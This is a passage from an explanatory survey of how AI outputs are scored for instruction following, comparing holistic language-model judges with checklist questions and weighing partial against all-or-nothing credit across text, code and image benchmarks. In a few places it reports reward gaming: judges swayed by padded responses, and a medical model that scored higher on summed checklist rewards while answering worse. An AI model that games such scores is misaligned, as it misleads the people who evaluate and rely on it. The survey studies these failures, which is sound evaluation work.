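| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.589 / 0.561 | 0.460 / 0.599 | 0.489 / 0.555 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.521 / 0.523 | 0.438 / 0.510 | 0.410 / 0.523 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.397 / 0.359 | 0.257 / 0.412 | 0.208 / 0.415 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.359 / 0.429 | 0.263 / 0.428 | 0.189 / 0.409 |

When the whole request was in one message, three of these four judges did about as well or better without the list. They did worse without it when some constraints came from earlier in the conversation or from a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer gives the model). This is probably because a judge without a list has to find the constraints itself, and misses some when they are scattered.

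A defender of holistic judgement can fairly object that this test leaves out the cases where a holistic reader should do best. It includes no pairs in which each response meets a constraint that the other fails, and the annotators removed pairs in which the less faithful response was better written. The test still sets a minimum standard, because any sensible overall judgement should rank a response higher if it meets strictly more constraints and is otherwise about equal. Even the best of these judges falls well short of that standard.

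Judges can also be too generous when they consider the whole response. *LIFT* (2026) tested judges that saw the full request and the complete response but had to assess only one constraint. People had found 78 failures among the 305 cases. Qwen2.5-32B passed 279 cases and Gemma-4-31B passed 292, so they missed at least 52 and 65 of the failures, respectively. Judges that saw only the relevant part of the response did better.

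Length also distracts judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded 50 responses with elaboration that added no new facts. Three judges favoured the padded versions, by 0.24 to 0.44 on a measure where 0 means no preference. They also recognised quality, preferring a complete response to a shortened one in 88% to 100% of cases. Padding is a particular problem for requests with many constraints, since these often include a limit on length.

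Vision-language judges have a related weakness. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), they favoured the more informative of two answers about an image, even when it was wrong. Their accuracy was above 65% when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of cases, but fell to just above chance when it was wrong in 50%. These judges assessed written answers, so the result may not apply to VQAScore, which uses only one image and one question.

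### No record of which constraint failed

The missing record also matters when two judges disagree about which response is better. Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef (2026) point out that if each judge only makes a single choice, there is no way to find out why they disagree. *SESSE* replaces that choice with narrower questions, such as which response better satisfies a particular property, and lets the majority of the answers decide. Anyone can then recheck an individual answer.

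Keeping this record lowered accuracy. On a general test of preferences, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 94.5% with a single choice to 93.3% with the questions, which was not a statistically significant difference. The weaker Gemini Flash Lite fell from 88.0% to 82.0%. The questions worked especially badly for code because they can't capture whether a program runs. A function can satisfy every style constraint and still crash. But a holistic judge that only reads the code doesn't run it either, so this is more an argument for unit tests than for holistic judgement.

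### Reasons, panels and visible lists

The judge can supply the missing record by writing its reasons before the score. If it writes that the invitation gives 5 May instead of 4 May, the company knows what to correct. But the judge may not mention every constraint, and writing reasons doesn't always improve the verdict. In the LLMBar tests, giving GPT-4 general rules, such as one to put faithful execution of the instruction first, raised its accuracy on the misleading pairs from 73.1% to 80.8%. Also asking it for reasons first lowered accuracy to 76.6%, because GPT-4 often favoured the more polished response in its reasons.

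Newer models can reason at length before they answer, which improves their judgments, but unevenly. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that reasoning raised judges' resistance to several biases, not including the preference for length, from 83–91% to 91–94%. When Wen and colleagues switched off reasoning in GLM-4.6, its correlation fell from 0.422 to 0.284 if the model had the list, but only from 0.270 to 0.253 if it did not. Reasoning seems to help more when the judge is told which constraints to consider.

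Another reply is to use several judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues, in which a panel of smaller, varied models matched human judgements better than one large judge and cost less. Repeated votes from one model also help a little. With seven votes instead of one, GLM-4.6's correlation on whole responses rose from 0.270 to 0.304, and two more votes brought no gain. Voting reduces random errors, but it can't remove a preference that all the judges share, such as one for longer answers.

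Judges can also disagree too much for their combined vote to be meaningful. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a checklist compared science answers from the trained and untrained models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. Averaging the two results would suggest a near tie, which neither judge reported.

The most promising reply is to show the judge the list of constraints but still ask for one score. The judge is then less likely to overlook the date, and can still give it more weight than the addressee. Gunjal and colleagues found that seeing the list made judges of every size better at recognising the answer that medical practitioners had approved, and helped small judges most. A model trained on the judge's scores reached 35.9% on HealthBench, a medical test, when the judge saw the list, and 23.9%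 when it did not. HealthBench uses checklists, which favours training with the list, but models trained with it also did somewhat better on multiple-choice science questions.

Judges given the same checklist can still rank models differently. Malaquias Jr. gave three judges identical checklists and asked each for a score from 1 to 10. The two judges that differed most gave the same rank to only 7 of 16 models, though the rankings from single scores were close overall, with an average correlation of 0.986. When the judges answered each item separately, the number of matching ranks rose to 14, and removing unsuitable items raised it to 16. That perfect agreement is partly a product of the method, since the filter that removed items used the same judges and models. Agreement between judges also doesn't prove that they are right, which would take a comparison with people.

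This compromise also gives up an advantage of holistic judgement, because someone has to write the list. When Gunjal and colleagues had a model write the lists without access to a good reference answer, the HealthBench score fell from 35.9% to 32.0%.

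## The case for splitting the request into questions for a model

Decomposed verification also needs a list, and its supporters think the list is worth the work. With this method, a judge can check constraints that simple programs can't, such as whether the invitation addresses retailers. The company can also see what to fix from a "no", which it can't do from a holistic score. The judge's task is easier too, because it decides only one narrow point at a time.

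The answers also show where a system is weak, which an overall score does not. *XIFBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave models the same requests in six languages and scored all the responses with one set of English questions. Scores were lower in Swahili, which has far less training data, than in English. They fell least on format and numbers, and most on style and on situations, such as writing in an assigned role.

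### InFoBench's questions and ratio

InFoBench pairs 500 requests with 2,250 questions, and many later tests have adopted its method. About half the requests form an easy set from earlier research, averaging 2.7 questions each. Qin and colleagues added a hard set that spans 72 subject areas and averages 6.3 questions per request. The questions cover content, language, style, format and numbers.

One of the hard requests is for ten one-sentence hotel reviews and a short summary of them. Its checklist has eight questions, in substance:

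1. Does the text include hotel reviews?
2. Are there exactly ten, from ten different customers?
3. Is each review one sentence long?
4. Are five positive and five negative?
5. Does each begin with "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number?
6. Does a summary follow the reviews?
7. Does the summary have two sentences?
8. Does it capture the overall sentiment and the key points?

A program could answer some of these questions, such as the fifth and seventh, but the fourth and eighth require understanding the text. Suppose a model writes a good response in which one of the ten reviews has two sentences. Question 3 gets a "no", because Qin and colleagues count even a minor deviation as a failure. The other seven questions get a "yes".

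The score for a whole test set is the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio, or DRFR:

DRFR = Σ r(i, j) / Σ m(i)

Here m(i) is the number of questions for request i, and r(i, j) is 1 if the answer to its question j is yes and 0 if it is no. The sums run over all requests and all their questions, so DRFR is a constraint-level rate. The original invitation, with the wrong date and no addressee, gets three yeses out of five. If a test set had only that invitation and the hotel reviews, DRFR would be (3 + 7)/(5 + 8) = 10/13, or 0.77.

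For the full test, GPT-4 answered the questions one at a time, with its earlier answers in its context. On a sample of 50 requests, each with responses from five models, this took an hour and cost about $19. Human experts took 24 hours and cost an estimated $1,416. GPT-4 agreed with their majority on 89% of the questions. The six models in the full test did best on content and style, and worst on numbers and language. A test limited to what a program can count would probably have made them look worse at following requests than they were.

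### AdvancedIF's criteria written by people

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to longer and messier requests. Most of its 1,645 test cases are conversations, in which some constraints come from earlier messages or a system prompt. In tests by Wen and colleagues, a prepared list helped judges most in cases like these. The person who wrote the final request also wrote its checklist of up to 20 questions, which helps keep the questions close to what the writer meant. Other people then reviewed the checklist over several rounds.

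In one example, a user wants five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, ordered from shortest to longest. Each hike needs its own section, with the trail's name in a bold, italic and underlined header, then one to three short paragraphs, and the duration in hours and minutes at the end. The user also wants two trails from the assistant's previous reply replaced with new ones. The expert turned this request into seven questions. The response got six yeses and one no, because its headers were bold but not italic or underlined. It scores 6/7, or 0.86, by constraint and 0 by task.

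AdvancedIF uses the task-level rate, with the reasoning model o3-mini answering the questions. GPT-5 had the highest rate in the original tests in late 2025, averaging 77.9% over the three kinds of request. He and colleagues kept only requests on which a model had already failed, so this average doesn't show how often GPT-5 fails ordinary users. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) uses AdvancedIF's single-message requests and reports both the task-level and the constraint-level rate.

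### From an image prompt to questions

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write questions for image prompts such as "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean." Writing them by hand for thousands of prompts would take a long time.

GPT-3, guided by 15 worked examples, first lists the elements of the prompt: dog, beach, ocean, wet, standing and next to. It assigns each to one of 12 categories, such as animal or location, so researchers can compare scores by category. It then writes two questions per element, one whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is the element itself. For "wet", these are "Is the dog wet?" and "Is the dog wet or dry?"

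Next, a second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone. TIFA discards a question if the two models disagree on the answer. This step can catch problems like the one in the draft for this prompt, which contains "What type of place is this?" twice, once with "beach" as the right answer and once with "ocean". People reviewed 1,000 of the questions that passed the filter and found only seven unreasonable.

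Finally, a vision-language model answers the remaining questions about the generated image. The score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones:

score = (1/N) × number of matching answers

where N is the number of questions. The published test has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions, or about six per prompt.

Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, found that lists like these often contain duplicate questions and questions that cover several facts at once. Their alternative builds on the philosopher Donald Davidson's work on breaking a sentence's meaning into simple statements. A language model turns the prompt into short records. The record for an object has one item, the record for a property has two (the object and the property), and the record for a relation has three (the relation and the two objects it connects). The model then rewrites each record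 as a yes/no question. Finally, it notes which questions depend on others, since asking whether the dog is wet makes sense only if there is a dog. Separate steps worked better than a single step because each had room for more than 20 worked examples, while the single step had room for fewer than ten.

For the wet dog, these rules should produce seven questions:

| Record | Question |
|---|---|
| dog | Is there a dog? |
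| beach | Is there a beach? |
| ocean | Is there an ocean? |
| dog, wet | Is the dog wet? |
| dog, standing | Is the dog standing? |
| on, dog, beach | Is the dog on the beach? |
| next to, dog, ocean | Is the dog next to the ocean? |

An image that is right except for a dry dog scores 6/7, and the one "no" shows what is wrong with it. None of TIFA's twelve draft questions is about whether the dog is on the beach, so a picture of a wet dog on a pier by the ocean, with a beach in the background, could get full marks.

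To test their method, Cho and colleagues had people write records for 30 prompts, and three experts matched the generated questions to these records. Precision, the share of questions that matched a record, was 92.2%, and recall, the share of records that had a matching question, was 100%. When GPT-3.5 did the matching for 160 prompts, precision was 98.3% and recall was 96.0%.

The mismatches behind the 92.2% include some bad questions and some reasonable differences about how finely to split a prompt. For "A table topped with bags of luggage and purses", the method produced a question about whether the purses are on the table, which seems fair, though the human records had left it implicit. For a prompt that mentioned giraffes "in their enclosure", it produced a question about whether the enclosure is theirs, which can't be judged from a picture.

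### What makes a good question

A good question comes from the request alone, not from the response or the list writer's idea of a good answer. Li, Chen and colleagues told GPT-4o, which wrote their questions, to use only the explicit wording of each request. For the request "What color goes best with teal?", their guidelines allow a question about whether the response names a suitable colour, but not one about whether it explains the choice, because the user didn't ask for a reason.

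This rule can be too strict. A user who asks for a picture of a ripe tomato squeezed tightly in a fist surely expects juice, even though the prompt doesn't mention it. In *Easier Painting Than Thinking*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) include such implied elements in a test with 1,080 prompts and about 13,500 questions. They argue that if the judge had to work out the implied results itself, its errors would accumulate. With a checklist, the person or model writing the questions works them out once.

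The choice greatly affects what a test shows. The image generator Qwen-Image-2512 got 83.7% of the elements right on prompts that spell everything out, but 51.7% on prompts that require inference. Nano Banana Pro, the best of the 38 generators tested, scored 89.7% and 82.7%. A checklist limited to explicit wording would have hidden most of the gap between the two generators. It is probably better to include what the request clearly implies and have people check those questions carefully, since they may disagree about what counts as clearly implied.

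A good question is also atomic, meaning that it covers only one fact. A constraint that looks like a single requirement often contains more than one. Li, Chen and colleagues give the example "Maintain a neutral but informative tone", which contains two, since a response can be neutral without being informative. If one question covers both, a "no" doesn't show which one failed, and the judge has to decide how to score a response that meets only one. Similarly, a "no" to "Is there a blue motorcycle?" could mean that the motorcycle is missing or that it is red, so the motorcycle and its colour need separate questions.

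Even experts write compound questions. The second question about the hotel reviews covers both the number of reviews and the number of customers. The question about the hike headers covers the sections, the trail names and three kinds of formatting. If the expert had split that question into four, one for the sections with their headers and one each for bold, italics and underlining, the same response would have met eight of ten constraints and scored 0.8 instead of 0.86.

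Splitting has no natural stopping point, so the number of questions per request varies widely. *RubricEval* (2026), a test of judges, draws on checklists from several earlier tests. For requests with a system prompt, the checklists from SysBench average 2.5 questions and those from AdvancedIF average 9.8. Some of this difference must come from the requests themselves, but a constraint-level rate of 90% on one test doesn't mean the same as 90% on the other.

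Finally, a good question is answerable. One easy request in InFoBench is for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews, and one question on its checklist is whether the questionnaire is helpful. Qin and colleagues point out that people struggle to agree on what "helpful" means. Cho and colleagues had the same trouble with prompts from real users, which led to questions such as whether a city is "highly detailed" or an image is "8k". Their human raters disagreed with the model and with each other.

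Whoever writes the list can replace a vague question with a more specific one. For the invitation, "Does the text avoid slang and contractions?" would get more consistent answers than "Is the tone formal?" But an invitation could avoid both and still sound chatty. Decomposed verification can check tone, which most programs can't, but it doesn't remove the disagreement that led Zhou and colleagues to leave tone out.

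### Errors in the splitting

A model that splits a request can omit a constraint, invent one, count one twice or lose a relation between two parts. These errors matter more than a single wrong answer from a judge because they affect the scoring of every response to the request.

Leaving out a constraint makes scores too high, because responses that violate it aren't penalized. The omission is also hard to notice, because the answers to the other questions don't reveal it. The XIFBench guidelines give an example in which a user asks for information "as a journalist covering border news", and a faulty list covers the information but not the journalist's perspective. Two annotators examined GPT-4o's lists for 60 requests and found 93.3% of them complete, so four lists left something out.

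An invented constraint can instead cause a response to fail even though it does exactly what the user wanted. If the list for the teal request included a question about reasons, the plain answer "coral" would lose a point, and a model trained on such scores would learn to add explanations nobody wanted. Invented constraints were rare in XIFBench, where 99.8% of the questions were based on the request's explicit wording.

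A less favourable figure comes from He and colleagues, who trained Llama 4 Maverick on thousands of lists written by experts. When another model matched the lists it generated against experts' lists for the same requests, F1 was 0.639 before training and 0.790 after. If precision and recall were equal, about a fifth of the trained model's questions would have no counterpart in the expert's list, and the model would miss about a fifth of the expert's questions. Some of these mismatches are probably harmless, because reasonable people can also split a request differently. Still, the result suggests that XIFBench's low error rates may not hold for all requests.

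Counting a constraint twice gives it too much weight. For the prompt "A chair in the corner on a boat", TIFA produced five questions, two about whether there is a chair in the corner, two about whether the scene is a boat, and one about whether the chair is on the boat. A picture with the chair in the middle of the boat fails two of the five and scores 0.6. Without the duplicates, it would fail one of three and score 0.67. A picture with the chair in the corner of a living room fails three of the five and scores 0.4, but would score 0.33 without the duplicates. TIFA plans two questions per element, which would weight every element equally if both were always kept. The scores are distorted when some elements keep two questions and others keep one.

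Cho and colleagues measured how often these faults occur. Experts judged the questions that three methods produced for 30 prompts, including VQ²A, an older question generator. The table adds the rates from XIFBench, all in percent:

| Source of the questions | Have a basis in the request | Leave nothing out | Atomic | Unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for XIFBench | 99.8 | 93.3 (of lists) | 95.9 | – |
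| Davidsonian Scene Graph | 92.2 | 100 (of records) | 96.5 | 97.5 |
| TIFA | – | – | 78.5 | 65.4 |
| VQ²A | – | – | 3.9 | 89.5 |

The figures in the "Leave nothing out" column aren't directly comparable, because a list with ten constraints counts as incomplete if it misses even one. VQ²A's low rate for atomic questions comes from questions like "A human is right to what?", which can have many correct answers. When GPT-3.5 repeated the count of unique questions on 160 prompts, the rate was 90.5% for the Davidsonian Scene Graph and 73.4% for TIFA. GPT-3.5 wrongly treated "Is the ostrich standing?" and "Is the ostrich on the couch?" as duplicates, apparently because the wording is similar.

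Making questions atomic can also create duplicates. The XIFBench guidelines approve of splitting "a short, concise summary" into two questions, one about whether the summary is short and one about whether it is concise. A three-page summary fails both, so it loses two points for what most users would consider one fault. Merging the questions would avoid this but would also hide cases where a summary is short but wordy, so whoever writes the list has to decide which problem is worse.

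Critics of splitting stress one error most: losing the relation between parts of a request, as in Lin and colleagues' example of the angry person on the phone. This can happen in text too. If the company wants the showroom's address only in the last sentence, a list that only checks whether the invitation gives the address leaves out where it must appear.

The Davidsonian Scene Graph reduces this problem by recording each relation separately. Its recall counts relations along with objects and properties, so the figures of 96% and 100% suggest that it rarely misses a relation. But the records also have to name things clearly. If a prompt describes two people, the model has to call them something like "the angry person" and "the happy person" in every question, or the judge can't tell them apart.

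Supporters can reply that these errors are easier to correct than those of a holistic judge. A checklist exists before anyone scores a response, so people can compare it with the request and correct it once for every system. Li, Wang and colleagues had people verify all of their roughly 13,500 questions. This works for a fixed test set, but when a company wants to score responses to a request a customer has just typed, usually nobody has time to check the list, and any mistakes the model made in writing it affect the scores.

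## Whether partial success should earn partial credit

Even with a good checklist and correct verdicts, an evaluator has to decide how much credit a partly successful response deserves. The invitation with the wrong date and no addressee scores 0.6 if each constraint earns credit separately and 0 if the response must meet them all. The list of Ozark hikes whose headers were bold but not italic or underlined scores 0.86 and 0 under the same two rules. Most people would not send the invitation but would use the list of hikes, so neither rule fits both cases.

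All-or-nothing scoring suits users who can't use a response with any fault. *CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) gives an example from programming. A developer asks for a web service that registers new users, with four constraints: use two named libraries, guard the database queries against injected commands, reject malformed emails and short passwords, and store passwords only as hashes. The model's code runs and meets the first two constraints, but it accepts any email and password and stores passwords as plain text. Scoring by the fraction of constraints met gives this code 0.5, though no responsible developer would deploy it.

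A fraction also lets a model make up for failing one hard constraint by meeting several easy ones. Training that rewards this can make a model much worse, as happened to the medical model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which was trained on summed checklist scores.

Supporters of partial credit reply that all-or-nothing scoring discards information. It gives the same zero to code that misses one constraint and code that misses seven, so a developer can't see progress between versions or find out what to fix. On a hard enough test, it can't even distinguish good models from bad ones. *EIFBENCH* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models requests that each combine about eight smaller tasks and 74 constraints. On the 450 requests that involve a dialogue between two people, the best models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, fully satisfied two each (0.44%). GPT-4o satisfied one, and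 the other 15 models satisfied none. When scored by the share of constraints they satisfied, the same models ranged from 16% to 79%.

Zou and colleagues also measured how often a model met every constraint of one of the smaller tasks within a request. DeepSeek-R1 met 79% of the constraints and completed 35% of the smaller tasks, but only 0.4% of the whole requests. If the user can use each part separately, the 35% figure is the most informative.

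All-or-nothing scores also magnify the scorer's mistakes. If a judge has an independent 95% chance of being right about each constraint, it gets all ten verdicts for a ten-constraint request right about 60% of the time. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of programs. For requests with five constraints, the share of responses that met every constraint was 81.5% by GPT-4o's verdicts and 57.4% by the programs'. With more constraints, the figures were 65.7% and 21.3%.

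Much of this disagreement depends on how the response will be used. If a person will read and correct it, the fraction of constraints met indicates how much work remains, but only roughly, because one unmet constraint can take a second to fix and another can require a complete rewrite. If the response goes straight to a customer or into other software, the all-or-nothing score is closer to its value.

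A fractional score still treats each constraint as all or nothing. Xu and colleagues show a poem by Claude Opus 4.6 that had to follow a rule about quoted words and begin each sentence with the last word of the one before. The poem follows the first rule and gets two of the three links between sentences right, but one sentence ends with "sea" and the next begins with "Sea-light", so the checking program fails the poem on the second rule. The poem scores 0.5 because it meets one of two constraints. It would have scored 0.75 if each link had counted as a separate constraint.

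### Four ways to combine verdicts

The usual rules are the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean, the product and the all-or-nothing rule. For k constraints with scores s₁ to sₖ between 0 and 1, they are:

arithmetic mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ) / k

geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ)^(1/k)

product = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ

all-or-nothing = 1 if every score reaches the pass mark, otherwise 0

If every verdict is 1 or 0, the last three rules always give the same result, because a single failure makes each of them return 0. They differ when the judge gives graded scores, such as the probability that the response meets each constraint. The table below applies them to four sets of scores, with a pass mark of 0.5.

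| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Product | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.74 on all five constraints | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 0.9 on all five constraints | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 0.9 on all ten constraints | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |

The arithmetic mean gives 0.74 both to a response with one clear failure and to a response with none, while the other rules give the two responses different scores.

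If the scores are accurate probabilities and the constraints are independent, their product is the probability that the response meets every constraint. But if the judge scores each constraint 0.9, the product falls from 0.59 for five constraints to 0.35 for ten, which makes it a poor way to compare responses to requests with different numbers of constraints. The geometric mean corrects for the number of constraints and still penalises a low score. The all-or-nothing rule considers only whether each score reaches the pass mark, so a response that scores 0.51 on every constraint passes, but one with a single score of 0.49 fails.

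Kamath and colleagues use both the arithmetic and geometric means in Soft-TIFA, their automatic scorer for images. For the prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", one generator drew the wrong number of bicycles and of cows. A vision-language model assigned a probability of 0.99 to each of the other five elements and less than one in ten million to each number. The arithmetic mean of the seven probabilities is 0.71, and the geometric mean is 0.01.

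One weakness of the geometric mean is that it depends heavily on how extreme the vision-language model's low scores are, which has little to do with the image. If the model had assigned 0.01 to each wrong number in this example, its scores would still have indicated that both were almost certainly wrong, but the geometric mean would have been 0.27.

### The gap in text, code and images

Xu and colleagues designed ComplexIF so they could add constraints without making a task impossible. They took requests from earlier tests, had a language model strip out the constraints, and turned the remaining topics into conversations. In the part that programs check, they added one to three constraints from IFBench at different points in a conversation. A language model worked each constraint into the user's message, and a program discarded the task if any number or quoted phrase had changed.

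GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 then played the assistant. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if at least one of up to eight final responses met every constraint. The models under test see the whole conversation and write only the final response. This part has 1,245 tasks. These are the average results for 14 models, in percent:

| Constraints in the task | Constraint-level rate | Task-level rate |
|---|---|---|
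| One | 33.4 | 33.4 |
| Two | 40.1 | 20.5 |
| Three | 37.6 | 12.5 |

Individual constraints did not become harder to meet as their number grew, but meeting all of them did. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the cause, since models broke constraints from early in the conversation no more often than recent ones. Being stronger also helped models less than one might expect. With three constraints, most models succeeded about a third as often as they did with one, whether their single-constraint rate was 16% or 41%. The two Gemini models succeeded about half as often.

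The other part of ComplexIF has 1,471 tasks with an average of 6.8 checklist items, such as keeping a persona. A judge scores most of the items, and Xu and colleagues averaged the results of three judges because scores vary by judge. The models met 90.6% of the items, but the share of tasks they fully satisfied ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%. On average, they fully satisfied 75.7% of tasks with at most three items, but only 28.3% of those with 15 or more.

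The gap in code is similar. CIFE has 1,000 Python tasks with about seven constraints each. GPT-4o-mini extracted each task's existing constraints and wrote new ones, and people and models then removed the vague or irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini also judged whether the code met the constraints. According to the paper's abstract, strong models met over 90% of constraints and fully satisfied 39–66% of tasks, but in the detailed results, the six models that met over 90% of constraints fully satisfied 58.6–84.0% of tasks.

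The best model, o3-mini, met 96.7% of the constraints and met every constraint in 84.0% of the tasks. When Gunnu and colleagues also required the code to work correctly, the share of tasks it fully satisfied fell from 84.0% to 72.0%, and GPT-4o's fell from 65.6% to 47.9%. In SWE-IF, where a linter checks most of the constraints, Zhong and colleagues found that most advanced models fully satisfied fewer than half of the tasks with three or more instructions.

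The gap is also wide for images. GenEval 2 has 800 prompts built from templates, each describing one to three objects with optional colours, materials, numbers, positions and actions. Kamath and colleagues call each of these elements an atom, so "three pink pigs" has three atoms. The prompts range from three to ten atoms, with 100 prompts at each length. For half of the benchmark, people checked each atom in the images from eight generators.

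The best generator, Qwen-Image, got 85.3% of the atoms right but only 35.8% of the whole prompts, after GPT-4o expanded each prompt into a detailed description. Without this expansion, Qwen-Image got 82.0% of the atoms and 26.8% of the prompts right, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image did better, with 84.4% and 31.0%.

These generators date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones also have a gap on harder prompts. *GENOLYMPIAD* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) combines both approaches in its scoring rule. An image gets zero if it fails any easy question, such as whether it shows many dice. If it passes them all, the relaxed score gives weighted credit for each hard question it passes, such as whether there are exactly 23 dice and whether they add up to 131. The strict score requires every answer to be right. Nano Banana Pro, the best image generator in the test, has a relaxed score of 40.0 and a strict one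 of 23.9.

Partial credit usually changes the size of the scores much more than the order of the models. In GenOlympiad, GPT-Image-2.5 leads Seedream 5.0 Pro on the relaxed score, 29.6 to 28.4, and trails it on the strict score, 14.9 to 15.1, but both gaps are very small. Harada and colleagues found the same order of models by either rate. Either rule is often enough for choosing the best model, but estimating how often a response will be usable requires the task-level rate.

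### Whether failures are independent

A constraint-level rate doesn't determine the task-level rate, because the same number of failures can be spread across many requests or concentrated in a few. Suppose two models answer the same ten requests, with five constraints each, and both miss ten of the 50 constraints, for a constraint-level rate of 80%. The first model misses one constraint in every request, so its task-level rate is 0%. The second misses all five constraints in two requests and none in the rest, so its task-level rate is 80%.

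If each model's failures were independent, both models would have a task-level rate of about 33% (0.8⁵). Comparing such a prediction with the actual rate shows whether failures tend to cluster in the same requests. The table below gives the predicted and actual rates for the three tests, in percent.

| Test | By constraint | By task | By task if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval 2, Qwen-Image | 85.3 | 35.8 | 38 |
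| CIFE, GPT-4o | 92.4 | 65.6 | 58 |
| ComplexIF, judged items, average of 14 models | 90.6 | 64.5 | 54 |
| ComplexIF, three programmed constraints, average of 14 models | 37.6 | 12.5 | 6 |

The prediction for GenEval 2 is the average of 0.853^k for k from 3 to 10, since each k has the same number of prompts. For CIFE, it is 0.924⁷. The predictions for ComplexIF account for differences between models and, for the judged items, approximately account for the different numbers of items per task. The result for three programmed constraints doesn't depend on these details, because even 0.40³, which uses the highest average rate for any number of constraints, is 6.4%, about half the actual 12.5%.

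At first sight, failures in images look independent and failures in text and code look clustered. But the close match for GenEval 2 hides a pattern. Kamath and colleagues give results by prompt length for unexpanded prompts. These are the figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, in percent, with predictions based on its atom-level rate of 84.4%:

| Atoms in the prompt | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
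|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction if independent | 60 | 51 | 43 | 36 | 31 | 26 | 22 | 18 |
| Actual rate | 58 | 58 | 42 | 36 | 18 | 20 | 12 | 4 |

The prediction is accurate up to six atoms and too high after that. Each actual rate comes from only about 50 images, but Qwen-Image shows the same pattern, with an actual rate of 2% at ten atoms instead of the predicted 14%.

Longer prompts contain more numbers and positions, the hardest atoms, but this explains only part of the drop. One ten-atom prompt asks for "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". Multiplying Gemini's average rates for each kind of atom in it gives 22%, far above 4%. The generator probably gets each atom right less often in a crowded picture. In that case, failures could cluster within prompts of the same length, and the average over all lengths would hide the clustering.

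Xu and colleagues ran their own test of independence for ComplexIF. The models did 3.0 percentage points better than independence predicts with two constraints and 6.0 points better with three. They attribute this to some tasks being hard on every constraint. Of the 1,168 tasks they analysed, 421 were solved by none of the 14 models and 46 were solved by all of them.

Differences in difficulty between tasks can produce this result even if failures within each task are independent. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of meeting each constraint in half of the tasks and a 16% chance in the other half. Its average is 38%, about the same as in ComplexIF. If every task has three constraints, the model would pass 21.6% of the easier tasks and 0.4% of the harder ones, or 11% overall. A model with a 38% chance of meeting each constraint in all tasks would pass only 5.5%.

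Clustering matters to users because it makes each extra constraint lower the chance of complete success by less than the simple calculation suggests. In ComplexIF, each added constraint reduced the average task-level rate to about 61% of its previous value, not 38%. Clustering also affects what developers should work on. A failed request usually fails in several places when failures cluster, so fixing one type of constraint will rescue few responses, whereas many responses are one correction away from complete success when failures are spread out.

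The evidence may overstate clustering. ComplexIF's filter for solvable tasks removes requests whose constraints conflict, where a model can meet some constraints but never all. Task-level rates on unfiltered requests would probably be lower and closer to the prediction. ComplexIF's judge also assesses all of a task's judged items at once, so a bad impression could affect several verdicts and create clusters that don't exist in the response. CIFE's judge likewise receives all the constraints together.

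Harada and colleagues kept the task the same while they added constraints. They gave models 216 writing tasks with one to ten compatible constraints, and programming tasks with one to six. The task-level rate still fell consistently for all ten models, so harder tasks can't be the only reason for the decline in other tests. The fall was regular enough that a simple statistical model using only the number of constraints, fitted to results for up to nine constraints, predicted the rate for ten with an average error of three percentage points.

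### Pooling constraints or averaging by request

ComplexIF pools all constraints to compute its constraint-level rate, while CIFE and EIFBench average by request. With pooling, a request with 20 constraints counts ten times as much as a request with two, while averaging gives both the same weight. For a test set, the two rates are related by:

pooled rate = average by request + covariance(k, share met) / average k

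Here k is the number of constraints in a request. If models meet a smaller share of the constraints in requests that have more of them, the covariance is negative and the pooled rate is lower than the average. The two are equal if every request has the same number of constraints, or if the share met doesn't depend on that number.

Pooling all items and averaging by request sometimes give similar results. In the programmed part of ComplexIF, the pooled rate is 37.5%, and averaging by request would give about 36.6%. In the judged part, the 24 longest tasks are 1.6% of the tasks but 4.0% of the items, yet the two methods give almost the same result because the share of items met varies little with task length.

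Averaging by request is safer when some lists split requests more finely than others. If one list divides a constraint about format into six questions, pooling gives that request more influence over the whole score, while averaging limits the effect to that request's share of the score. Pooling is better for measuring how often a model fails a particular type of constraint, since every attempt counts equally. The choice doesn't arise for the task-level rate, because each request counts once.

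### Partial credit in training

Developers also use these scores as rewards in training. In a common method, the model writes several responses to the same request, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every response misses at least one constraint, an all-or-nothing reward gives them all zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. A reward based on the fraction of constraints met can still favour a response that meets four over one that meets three.

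*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) found this problem in training on reasoning tasks. When the outcome was rewarded with only a 0 or 1, most groups gave the model no useful signal. A reward that combined yes/no verdicts on separate criteria produced steady improvement and the best results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

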